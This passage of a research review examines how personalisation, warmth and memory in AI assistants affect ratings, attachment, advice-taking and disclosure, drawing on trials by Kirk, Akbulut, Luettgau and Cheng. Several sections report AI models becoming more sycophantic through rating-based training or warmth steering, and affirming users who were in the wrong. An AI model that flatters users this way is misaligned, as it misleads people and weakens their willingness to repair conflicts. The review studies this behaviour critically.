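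| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | +4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | 0.7 |

An increase of half a point out of ten is larger than it looks, because most conversations had similar scores. The increases come to about 0.35 standard deviations for sycophancy and 0.58 for relationship-seeking. Specificity seems to have mattered at least as much as the other two traits together, which is reassuring, since concrete answers are usually better. However, these are correlations. Nobody varied the traits one at a time, and a participant may have liked an agreeable conversation for some other reason.

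The increases in sycophancy and warmth come from training on ratings, and the comparison does not show that personalisation caused them. The individual model had the highest average on both traits, but the prompted model, which was also personalised, had the lowest. The prompted model's result is the reverse of what Jain's team found when they gave models a memory profile, perhaps because the prompted model wrote so little.

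Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which people approve of certain traits, training strengthens those traits, and people approve of them again. Their experiment supports each step within a short conversation. They did not measure whether anyone became attached to a model, relied on bad advice or changed an opinion. The woman with the café plan can rate a reply within seconds, but she will not know whether the advice was good until the rent is due. Liking may also fade, as the appeal of warm models did over a month in a separate experiment.

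Even within the hour, measures of preference disagreed. Participants' ratings and the prices they named agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they talked to first and how much they wrote to each, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A company that selects a model by tracking usage may therefore choose a different one than if it asked its users.

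### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

Researchers had tested methods like P-DPO mostly on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details, self-description and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

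The researchers scored each simulated ranking with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of all six possible pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A perfect match scores 1 and guessing averages 0. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the ratings that person had just given.

| Source of the prediction | Average τ | Correct favourite |
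|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Across the whole sample, the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as people did. A simulation can get the average right while being wrong about most individuals, because many errors cancel out. Such a simulation can show which of several models is generally more popular, but it can't reliably show whether a model suits a particular person, which is what a personalisation benchmark is meant to test.

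The original test of P-DPO shows the risk of relying on simulated raters. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, it preferred P-DPO's answers to a pooled model's in 62% to 66% of cases. When real people judged later, the figure was 51%. The setups differed, and the simulated figures rest on only 76 comparisons, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points. Even so, only the simulated result suggested a substantial gain.

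Simulated users also behaved differently from real ones. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time, whereas people showed only a mild preference for the last position. The simulated users chose safe topics such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Real conversations about emotional wellbeing were the most varied of all, but simulated ones on that subject were nearly alike.

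For research on sycophancy, the most serious difference between real and simulated users is in how the user and the model influence each other. Real participants rarely flattered the model, averaging 1.2 out of 10, while simulated users averaged 3.4. When a real user became more flattering, the fine-tuned models tended to become slightly more sycophantic in reply, but with simulated users they tended to become slightly less sycophantic. A simulated test of whether flattery escalates could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

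GPT-4o with a short profile is a basic simulator, and newer methods may do better, but studies of other tasks have found similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, complained less when things went wrong and often gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator. The simulators were least accurate when simulating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict real users' satisfaction with parts of a personalised research tool. The models did no better than always giving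 the most common answer.

This affects some benchmarks more than others. The memory benchmark MIST needs no judge, although its invented conversations may be unlike real ones. Results are much less well supported when a benchmark uses a language model to judge whether a user would be pleased. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that most research in the field relies on invented people or automated judges, and warns that this research may overestimate how well personalisation works.

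### Telling an assistant or letting it infer

At the end of the experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 participants about six ways an assistant could learn about them. The scores below combine how useful participants found each one, how much control it left them and how comfortable they felt with it.

| What the assistant learns from | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
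| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| The user's full chat history | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and similar details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, by camera | 36 |

The two methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74, and the other four averaged 53. Chat history, the basis of most commercial memory features, did fairly well overall. Participants scored it only about 6 points below written instructions on usefulness, but about 15 points below on control and 14 on comfort. They had just spent most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem a more natural method to them than it would to other people.

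People's written preferences also seem stable over time. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Their statements included requests for honesty and freedom from bias, but the same people favoured sycophancy in their ratings. A model trained on those ratings may therefore move away from what they asked for in writing.

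## Measuring attachment over weeks of use

People can say within minutes which reply they prefer, but a bond with an assistant takes longer to form. To study it, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks, and their findings depend heavily on what they measure.

### What to measure

Liking is the pleasure a person takes in a conversation. Researchers usually measure it by asking how engaging or likeable the assistant was. Wanting is the desire to have another conversation, and separation distress is sadness or unease when access ends. Researchers also record how long people use an assistant and assess wellbeing with standard questionnaires on loneliness, anxiety and depression.

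None of these measures shows dependency by itself. People like plenty of things they could easily give up, and many feel sad at the end of a holiday. Someone who spends three hours a day with an assistant may be writing software. Even among people who use AI for company, two people with similar amounts of use can differ in that one enjoys it casually and the other relies on it as a central way to manage emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. A lonely user may have been just as lonely before opening the app. To detect dependency, researchers need to track both the bond and its effect on the person's life.

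Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, because people seek out what they enjoy. But in some cases of gambling and drug use, a person goes on wanting something that gives less and less pleasure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for a milder version of this pattern in people who talk to AI. For example, a user might enjoy a warm assistant less in the fourth week than in the first, but mind more and more when the conversations stop.

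Decoupling is a warning sign rather than proof of harm. In a marriage, excitement can also fade while attachment deepens, and the marriage may still be good for both people. The test therefore has to include wellbeing.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

Kirk's team recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,820 reached the end. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

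Everyone used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers controlled its warmth with a steering vector, which they added to the model's internal calculations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state at one of its layers, and v is the vector, which the team trained on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. The multiplier λ sets the dose, and the trials used five doses from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (joking, confiding and claiming feelings), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Participants cannot easily get a steered model to change its style. When the team simulated users who asked for a different style, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

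The team also randomly assigned whether people discussed their emotional lives or British policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations.

The model became more sycophantic as it became warmer. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but the warm models probably still flattered people more, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be due to flattery.

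In the first session, participants rated the warm models about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By session twenty the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, which over 19 intervals comes to:

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

Novelty wearing off explains only about half of the change. The other half came from people getting used to the cold models and liking them better. Participants did not find the warm models more helpful at any point in the month.

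The measures of attachment went the other way. Each week, participants rated their agreement that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was about 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, because participants were about to lose daily access. They were also about to lose a paid task, which may have saddened some of them whatever they thought of the model. But pay was the same in every group, so it cannot explain the difference between the warm and cold models.

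Warm models also made people feel about 10 points better understood, but this feeling weakened over the weeks. People who had used them were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

Statements about sadness are easy to make, so the researchers added a test that took some of the participants' time. At the end they announced that they would shut down the servers, and let each person either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the model. Forty-four per cent stayed. The odds of staying were about half as high after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly divided people between the two trials. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest, so the average difference between warm and cold models was not significant.

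The team then sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress had risen or fallen. Among 23% of them, distress rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency forming. They expressed the effect of warmth as a number needed to harm:

1 / (share with warm models − share with cold models) = 23

In other words, one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people on warm models and 21% of people on cold ones showed it, so most of those who showed it with a warm model would probably have done so with a cold one too. The sorting also ignores the size of the change, so a person whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as one who came to dislike the model. The difference was larger between people who discussed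 their emotions with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at one extra case for every 11 people.

Using a warm model for four weeks had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant. Warm models raised people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

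Topic mattered slightly more. People who talked about their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about policy. Compared with the single-conversation group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not declined. Kirk's team therefore suspect that people who talked about their emotions missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though this comparison again uses groups from two separate trials.

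Attachment and appeal both peaked at a dose of λ = 0.5. People reacted against the warmest model, perhaps because they found claims of lived experience off-putting in a machine. Commercial models are close to this peak. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

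These results fit the idea that warmth can build a bond without bringing any benefit. They are weaker evidence of dependency, which has to persist, because the measurements ended on the last day and so cannot show how long the sadness lasted.

### What memory added

For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, recording facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and what the model had advised or said about itself. From the second day, the system added these summaries to Llama's input with an instruction to use them. For the other half, Llama had no record of earlier conversations. Participants rated the model's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the summaries and 33.0 without.

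It changed much less than warmth did:

| Outcome | Effect of memory | Effect of a warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | None detected | +7.4 points on average |
| Likeable | None detected | +5.4 points on average |
| Helpful | None detected | None detected |
| Signs of a bond with the model | Mostly none, with gains on some markers | +2.5 to +10.3 points on four attachment ratings |
| Emotional and social health | None detected | None detected |
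| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 points | +14.5 points |
| AI seems conscious | +4.5 points | +11.0 points |

Half the sample had memory, so the trial should have been able to detect effects of about three points out of 100 on the appeal ratings. Memory is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on how much people enjoy an assistant, at least within a month. The null result is more informative because the memory came with an instruction to use it, the same combination that made some models much more agreeable in the audit by Jain's team. Greater agreement apparently doesn't necessarily make people enjoy an assistant more, although the two experiments used different models.

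The shift towards seeing the model as a friend is small, about a fifth of the effect of warmth. It appeared within the first week and then stayed level, which suggests that it did not come from the slow accumulation of personal detail, since it should then have kept growing.

Warm models also seemed more personalised than they were. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them. A user who says in a survey that an assistant "really knows me" may be responding to its manner. Studies that relate attachment to how personalised people say their assistant feels will therefore partly measure warmth.

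The trial was a modest test because it covered only a month of ten-minute chats on assigned themes, whereas commercial assistants' memory can cover years. It did not test whether such memory creates material dependence. But the results weigh against the simpler fear that users become emotionally attached to an assistant as soon as it remembers them.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

A better-known experiment of the same length did not compare assistants with and without memory. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations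 about whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

In OpenAI's March 2025 account of the trial, voice use was associated with better wellbeing when it was brief and worse wellbeing when people used it for long periods each day. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The researchers revised their paper that October under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Claims that the trial shows voice or personal conversation changes loneliness therefore rely on the superseded account.

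The null result is also limited, because each of the three modes had about 330 users, too few to reliably detect effects much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

The remaining finding after the revision is a correlation between heavier voluntary use and worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot participants had. The researchers assigned the version at random but not the amount of use, and people who choose to talk to a chatbot for an hour a day differ in other ways from people who stop after five minutes.

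The woman who left her job may talk to an assistant for longer because she no longer has colleagues, and she may be lonelier for the same reason. In that case, leaving the job explains both, and the assistant might be making her evenings more bearable. Or the hours of chat may be replacing calls to friends, which would make use part of the cause of her loneliness. The correlation between use and loneliness would look the same in either case. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly solves the problem, because their circumstances can get worse after the first questionnaire. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, a co-author, was wary of people concluding that heavier use is necessarily bad for users.

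Kirk's team avoided this difficulty by fixing the length and number of sessions, but this also meant that nobody in the trial could lose control of their use.

### How many people use assistants this way

Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed roughly 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Emotional conversation made up a large part of use only for a small group of the heaviest voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The analysis covered only English conversations with American users, and it predates the running memory summaries that ChatGPT now uses. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers miss nuances and that the links with wellbeing are not causal.

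Surveys give much higher figures. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, cites a poll that found 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice. A third of Kirk's British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial, but only 4% did so daily.

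These figures are compatible with OpenAI's because the surveys count people, while OpenAI counted conversations. Someone who has 300 conversations a year, three of them about a divorce, is part of the third reported in the surveys, even though 99% of their conversations have nothing to do with feelings.

None of this measures dependency, since asking for advice about a divorce is ordinary. But Gawel's report does help explain the correlations. The share of users who turn to AI for such help rises to almost half among those with severe psychological distress, so emotional use would correlate with poor mental health even if it didn't affect anyone's mental health.

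### Whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo argues that researchers have used the words "attachment" and "addiction" too freely. The team checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

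By the demanding standard of classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay near the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction requires loss of control, use that crowds out other priorities, or persistence despite real harm, so seeking reassurance from a chatbot every evening does not qualify.

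The review is not exhaustive, because the records of the original database search were lost and the team had to reconstruct the set of studies afterwards. Its twelve studies, which cover a mix of care robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, did not demonstrate strict attachment, but they cannot show that it never occurs.

The UK trials supply some of what was missing, though less than their vocabulary suggests:

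| Part of attachment theory | Nearest measure in the UK trials | Effect of a warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to stay near | Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
| Turning to the figure in distress | Reliance, including a wish to discuss problems between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Using it as a secure base | None | – |
| Distress at separation | Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |

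Three of the four parts of attachment moved in the expected direction, and random assignment makes the cause fairly clear. But average agreement with the statement about sadness stayed below the middle of the scale. These results fit "attachment" well in the loose sense of a felt bond, while the strict sense would require much stronger feelings and evidence about the secure base. The trials provide almost no evidence about addiction, because participants attended short, paid sessions and had little opportunity to neglect their lives for the model.

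Researchers who prefer the term "addiction" rely on other evidence. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes a behavioural addiction framework based on clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people. Another team analysed 334 Reddit posts against six components of addiction, including conflict and relapse. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) reports that some posters could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer. These accounts show that some people experience something very like addiction, but not how many, because people without a problem rarely write about one.

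Questionnaires could estimate how many users are dependent, but only if they set a sensible threshold. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A scale that classes three quarters of users as dependent is probably counting a lot of ordinary habit as dependence. There is no official diagnosis to set the threshold, and according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, researchers borrow criteria from the American manual of mental disorders or adapt them from work on gaming and internet use.

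The clearest signs of strong attachment appear when a company changes its product. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and after each of two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder than its predecessor, and the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

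Boles notes that Reddit users are a self-selected group and that their posts are not clinical assessments. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary annoyance at losing a paid feature. Still, both updates changed how the chatbot behaved, not what it had stored about its users, so people can evidently feel this loss even when the stored information is intact. This agrees with the UK trials, where the chatbot's manner mattered more than its memory.

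*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the reactions of Replika users to withdrawal. Grief is at least as good a comparison, and it does not imply a disorder. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring real benefits, and that the danger is in leaving users exposed to whatever the company does next. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests a more useful test than the strength of the bond, which is whether a person repeatedly fails to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and whether this disrupts daily life. The editorial offers this as a hypothesis, which researchers could check by following users for some months after an update.

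The people most at risk are the hardest to study because a trial with a representative sample includes few of them and their conversations are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a group at Carnegie Mellon University is working from court documents in cases of alleged harm and exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The court documents leave out people who used chatbots without alleged harm, and *PRISM-X* showed that simulated users are a poor guide to how flattery builds up.

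## Measuring reliance on advice and the place of other people

A person can depend on an assistant without feeling anything for it. Suppose the woman with the café plan asks an assistant every evening what to do about the lease. She may do what it suggests, whether the suggestion is good or bad. She may tell it about her debts and a quarrel with her sister, and she may stop ringing her sister because she has already talked about her day with the assistant.

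Taking advice, taking bad advice, disclosing more and turning away from other people are separate outcomes. Any of them can change while the others stay the same, so a study that finds an increase in one is not evidence of an increase in the others.

### Five days of conversations about relationships

The trial that covers all four outcomes, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

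Before the trial, everyone filled in a long survey about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three models:

- The control model had no information about the participant and kept nothing between sessions.
- The memory model received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, updated every night.
- The survey model received a description of the participant that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the survey answers.

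On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory model 0.80 points and the survey model 0.94 points more personalised than the control.

The researchers measured closeness by asking people which of seven pictures best showed how close they were to the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session (d = 0.19), or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. It did not differ by condition, averaging 4.16 for the control model, 4.18 for the memory model and 4.22 for the survey model. The results are consistent with a difference between the memory and control models of about a quarter of a point in either direction, but not a much larger one.

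The d of 0.19, like the researchers' other values of d, is larger than it would be on the usual definition. They divided the effect by how much each person's answers varied from day to day, which is less than the variation between people.

| Outcome | Memory compared with control | Survey compared with control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, 1 to 7 | +0.03 | +0.06 | Planned |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12 | +0.17 | Planned |
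| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48 (significant) | +0.28 | Exploratory |
| Would act on the first day's advice, 1 to 7 | −0.34 (significant) | −0.39 (significant) | Exploratory |
| Regret about sharing information, 1 to 7 | +0.08 | +0.14 | Planned |

The researchers corrected the planned comparisons for the number of tests they ran, but not the exploratory ones. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant when there is no effect, so the exploratory results need checking in another study. The trial was designed to detect effects of d = 0.30 with 380 people in each group but ended with about 330, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

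Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growth in closeness to repeated exposure. The trial doesn't prove this, because no group spent the five days without a model. Participants may also have rated the chatbot differently as they got used to the questionnaire. The published list of topics runs from the ideals of a healthy relationship to a past hurt and a difficult conversation, so later sessions could have felt more intimate regardless of who was listening. It is safer to conclude only that personalisation did not noticeably speed up the growth in closeness, whatever caused it.

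### Taking advice

After each session, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would act on the advice the chatbot had given that day. Both personalised groups initially gave lower ratings than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive or presumptuous when a model seems to know them before any rapport has formed.

That could explain the survey group's reaction but not the memory group's, because the memory model had nothing to remember on the first day. Both models, however, had the same instructions, which told them that the user's personal context was available and that very few responses should be generic. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference. Since the two groups started almost equally low, the survey information may have added little to the effect of the instructions.

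The instructions stayed in place all week, so every later comparison with the control group also mixes their effect with that of the personal information. The published prompts for the personalised models also include a line about matching the user's tone and not escalating emotions. The control prompt lacks this line, although the paper describes a change of this kind as applying to all conditions.

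Willingness to act on the advice rose in every group during the week. It rose fastest in the survey group, whose shortfall had roughly halved by the fifth day.

A British trial points the other way. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most chose a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers randomised whether the model could see their personal details and their answers to questions about that part of their life. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those with the personalised model said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The difference is about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 8.

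The two trials measured different things, and a person can doubt advice on the day but still act on it later. The British model also had the user's answers about the subject under discussion, whereas DeepMind's survey model had a general profile of the user. Relevant information may improve advice enough to make it worth following.

Personalisation mattered much less than people's general tendency to follow advice from assistants. Across the eight groups that sought advice, 75.6% reported following it. Such self-reports tend to overstate how often people follow advice, however, since 59.5% of a control group that chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

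None of this shows over-reliance. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the messages their safety filter had flagged and judged that 0.09% of everything the model wrote was potentially harmful. The filter had stopped those messages from reaching anyone. People who sought advice were no better off in the long run than people who talked about hobbies, although participants with the personalised model reported higher wellbeing than those with the ordinary one.

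Adding personal references to an argument seems to do even less. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants it related the arguments to their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

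Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither tailoring nor warmth had a detectable effect on that decision. Without a plain assistant for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all those changes of mind to tailoring. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring on its own weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, perhaps because analogies about someone's job are irrelevant to floods. The decision had no right answer and nobody bore the consequences, so the changes of mind show that people deferred to an assistant but are not evidence of bad judgement.

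### Taking bad advice

A test of over-reliance needs advice that the researchers know to be wrong. At the end of the DeepMind trial, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected ten cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if every answer was possible. A window offered 20 suggestions from "the assistant". Ten were plausible, such as scratching lottery tickets, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal.

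People who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average (d = 0.17). If that result holds up, people used more of the good suggestions without using more of the bad ones, which is the opposite of over-reliance.

The task is a weak test of the fear about personal advice. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so the suggestions did not come from the personalised model and had nothing to do with the participant. At best, the task measures whether trust built in conversations about relationships carries over to an unrelated puzzle. Some of the "impossible" answers are also debatable. A magnetised steel paperclip can replace a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips, so some participants may have accepted those suggestions because they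 knew they could work.

Personal advice also differs from the paperclip task in that errors are hard to recognise. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which some assistants always gave correct advice and others always gave wrong advice. When participants received no feedback on their answers, assistants that had always been wrong were as persuasive as those that had always been right. A personalised assistant could make this worse by giving bad advice that sounds better suited to the user, but the paperclip task could not have detected that.

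### Disclosing more

Participants in all three groups of the DeepMind trial rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the week went on. The groups did not differ in these ratings or in their answers to a questionnaire at the end about how much they had revealed.

The researchers also had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in what participants wrote. The count rose by about 0.25 a session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group. Over the week, the memory group averaged 3.34 and the control group 3.04, a difference that was not quite statistically significant after correction. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences.

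People may therefore tell an assistant more when it has a memory, without feeling that they have been more open. But "I prefer red wine" and a confession of infidelity each count as one disclosure, so the count cannot show whether anyone revealed something they would rather have kept private. Participants in the personalised groups did not report significantly more regret, although the paper's summary figure suggests that the survey model may increase it. The figure also suggests that memory makes a model seem less creepy, but that difference was not significant either.

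Personalisation can also make people more guarded. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), agents that personalised without regard to users' privacy preferences raised more privacy concerns than agents that did not personalise. People also trusted them less and were less willing to use them. In the DeepMind trial, the models had instructions to use personal details subtly and not to mention having them. Users might share less with an assistant that mentions the personal details it has.

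### Asking other people

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert and a chatbot. Afterwards, participants were most comfortable with the chatbot, which they rated 0.62 points higher than a friend on a seven-point scale. Personalisation did not change their comfort with the chatbot.

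The researchers report that the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking people, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The survey group's reported advantage was 0.30 points for experts, which was significant, and 0.25 for friends, which was not. Those figures are relative to the group's slightly lower comfort with the chatbot, so its actual lead over the control group on experts was closer to 0.23 points.

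The researchers suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. Their other results give this explanation little support, because participants felt equally close to all three models and found them equally friendly. The study also lacked a group that didn't use AI, so the fall in comfort could have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

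The trial also measured how acceptable participants found it for other people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. By the end, participants in general had become more accepting of all three, but both personalised groups were less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the control group was. The trial found no sign within a week that personalisation draws people away from human advisers.

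### When the assistant takes the user's side

Larger effects have appeared in experiments that varied sycophancy rather than personalisation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

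The paper's best-known figure is that models affirm users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the results on the three sets of questions were 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49. A relative increase also can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the models' instructions. One model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

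| Sycophantic compared with critical model, 1 to 7 | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the reply came from a person changed the effect of sycophancy on how participants judged the dispute. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

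These effects are substantial for one conversation, but they measure the difference between a flattering model and a critical one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model, so the flattering model may have made people more stubborn, the critical one may have made them more contrite, or both. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, but the critical model blamed the user anyway, so some of the apologies it prompted may have been undeserved. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to an intention to use the model again, which is much weaker than continuing to use it without benefit.

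Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, the sycophantic model did not increase blame of the other person or reduce attempts to see that person's point of view. These outcomes differ slightly from those Cheng's team measured, but the result suggests that criticism produced part of the difference in the earlier study.

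Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision and found that AI advice narrowed the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions, even though the advice was sycophantic. They attribute this to people allowing for the flattery, on average, and still learning from the rest of the advice. Advice about a choice usually contains information that can move someone away from their first inclination, whereas a verdict on a quarrel may contain little other information.

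Cheng's experiments covered only brief exchanges. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

### Three weeks of agreement

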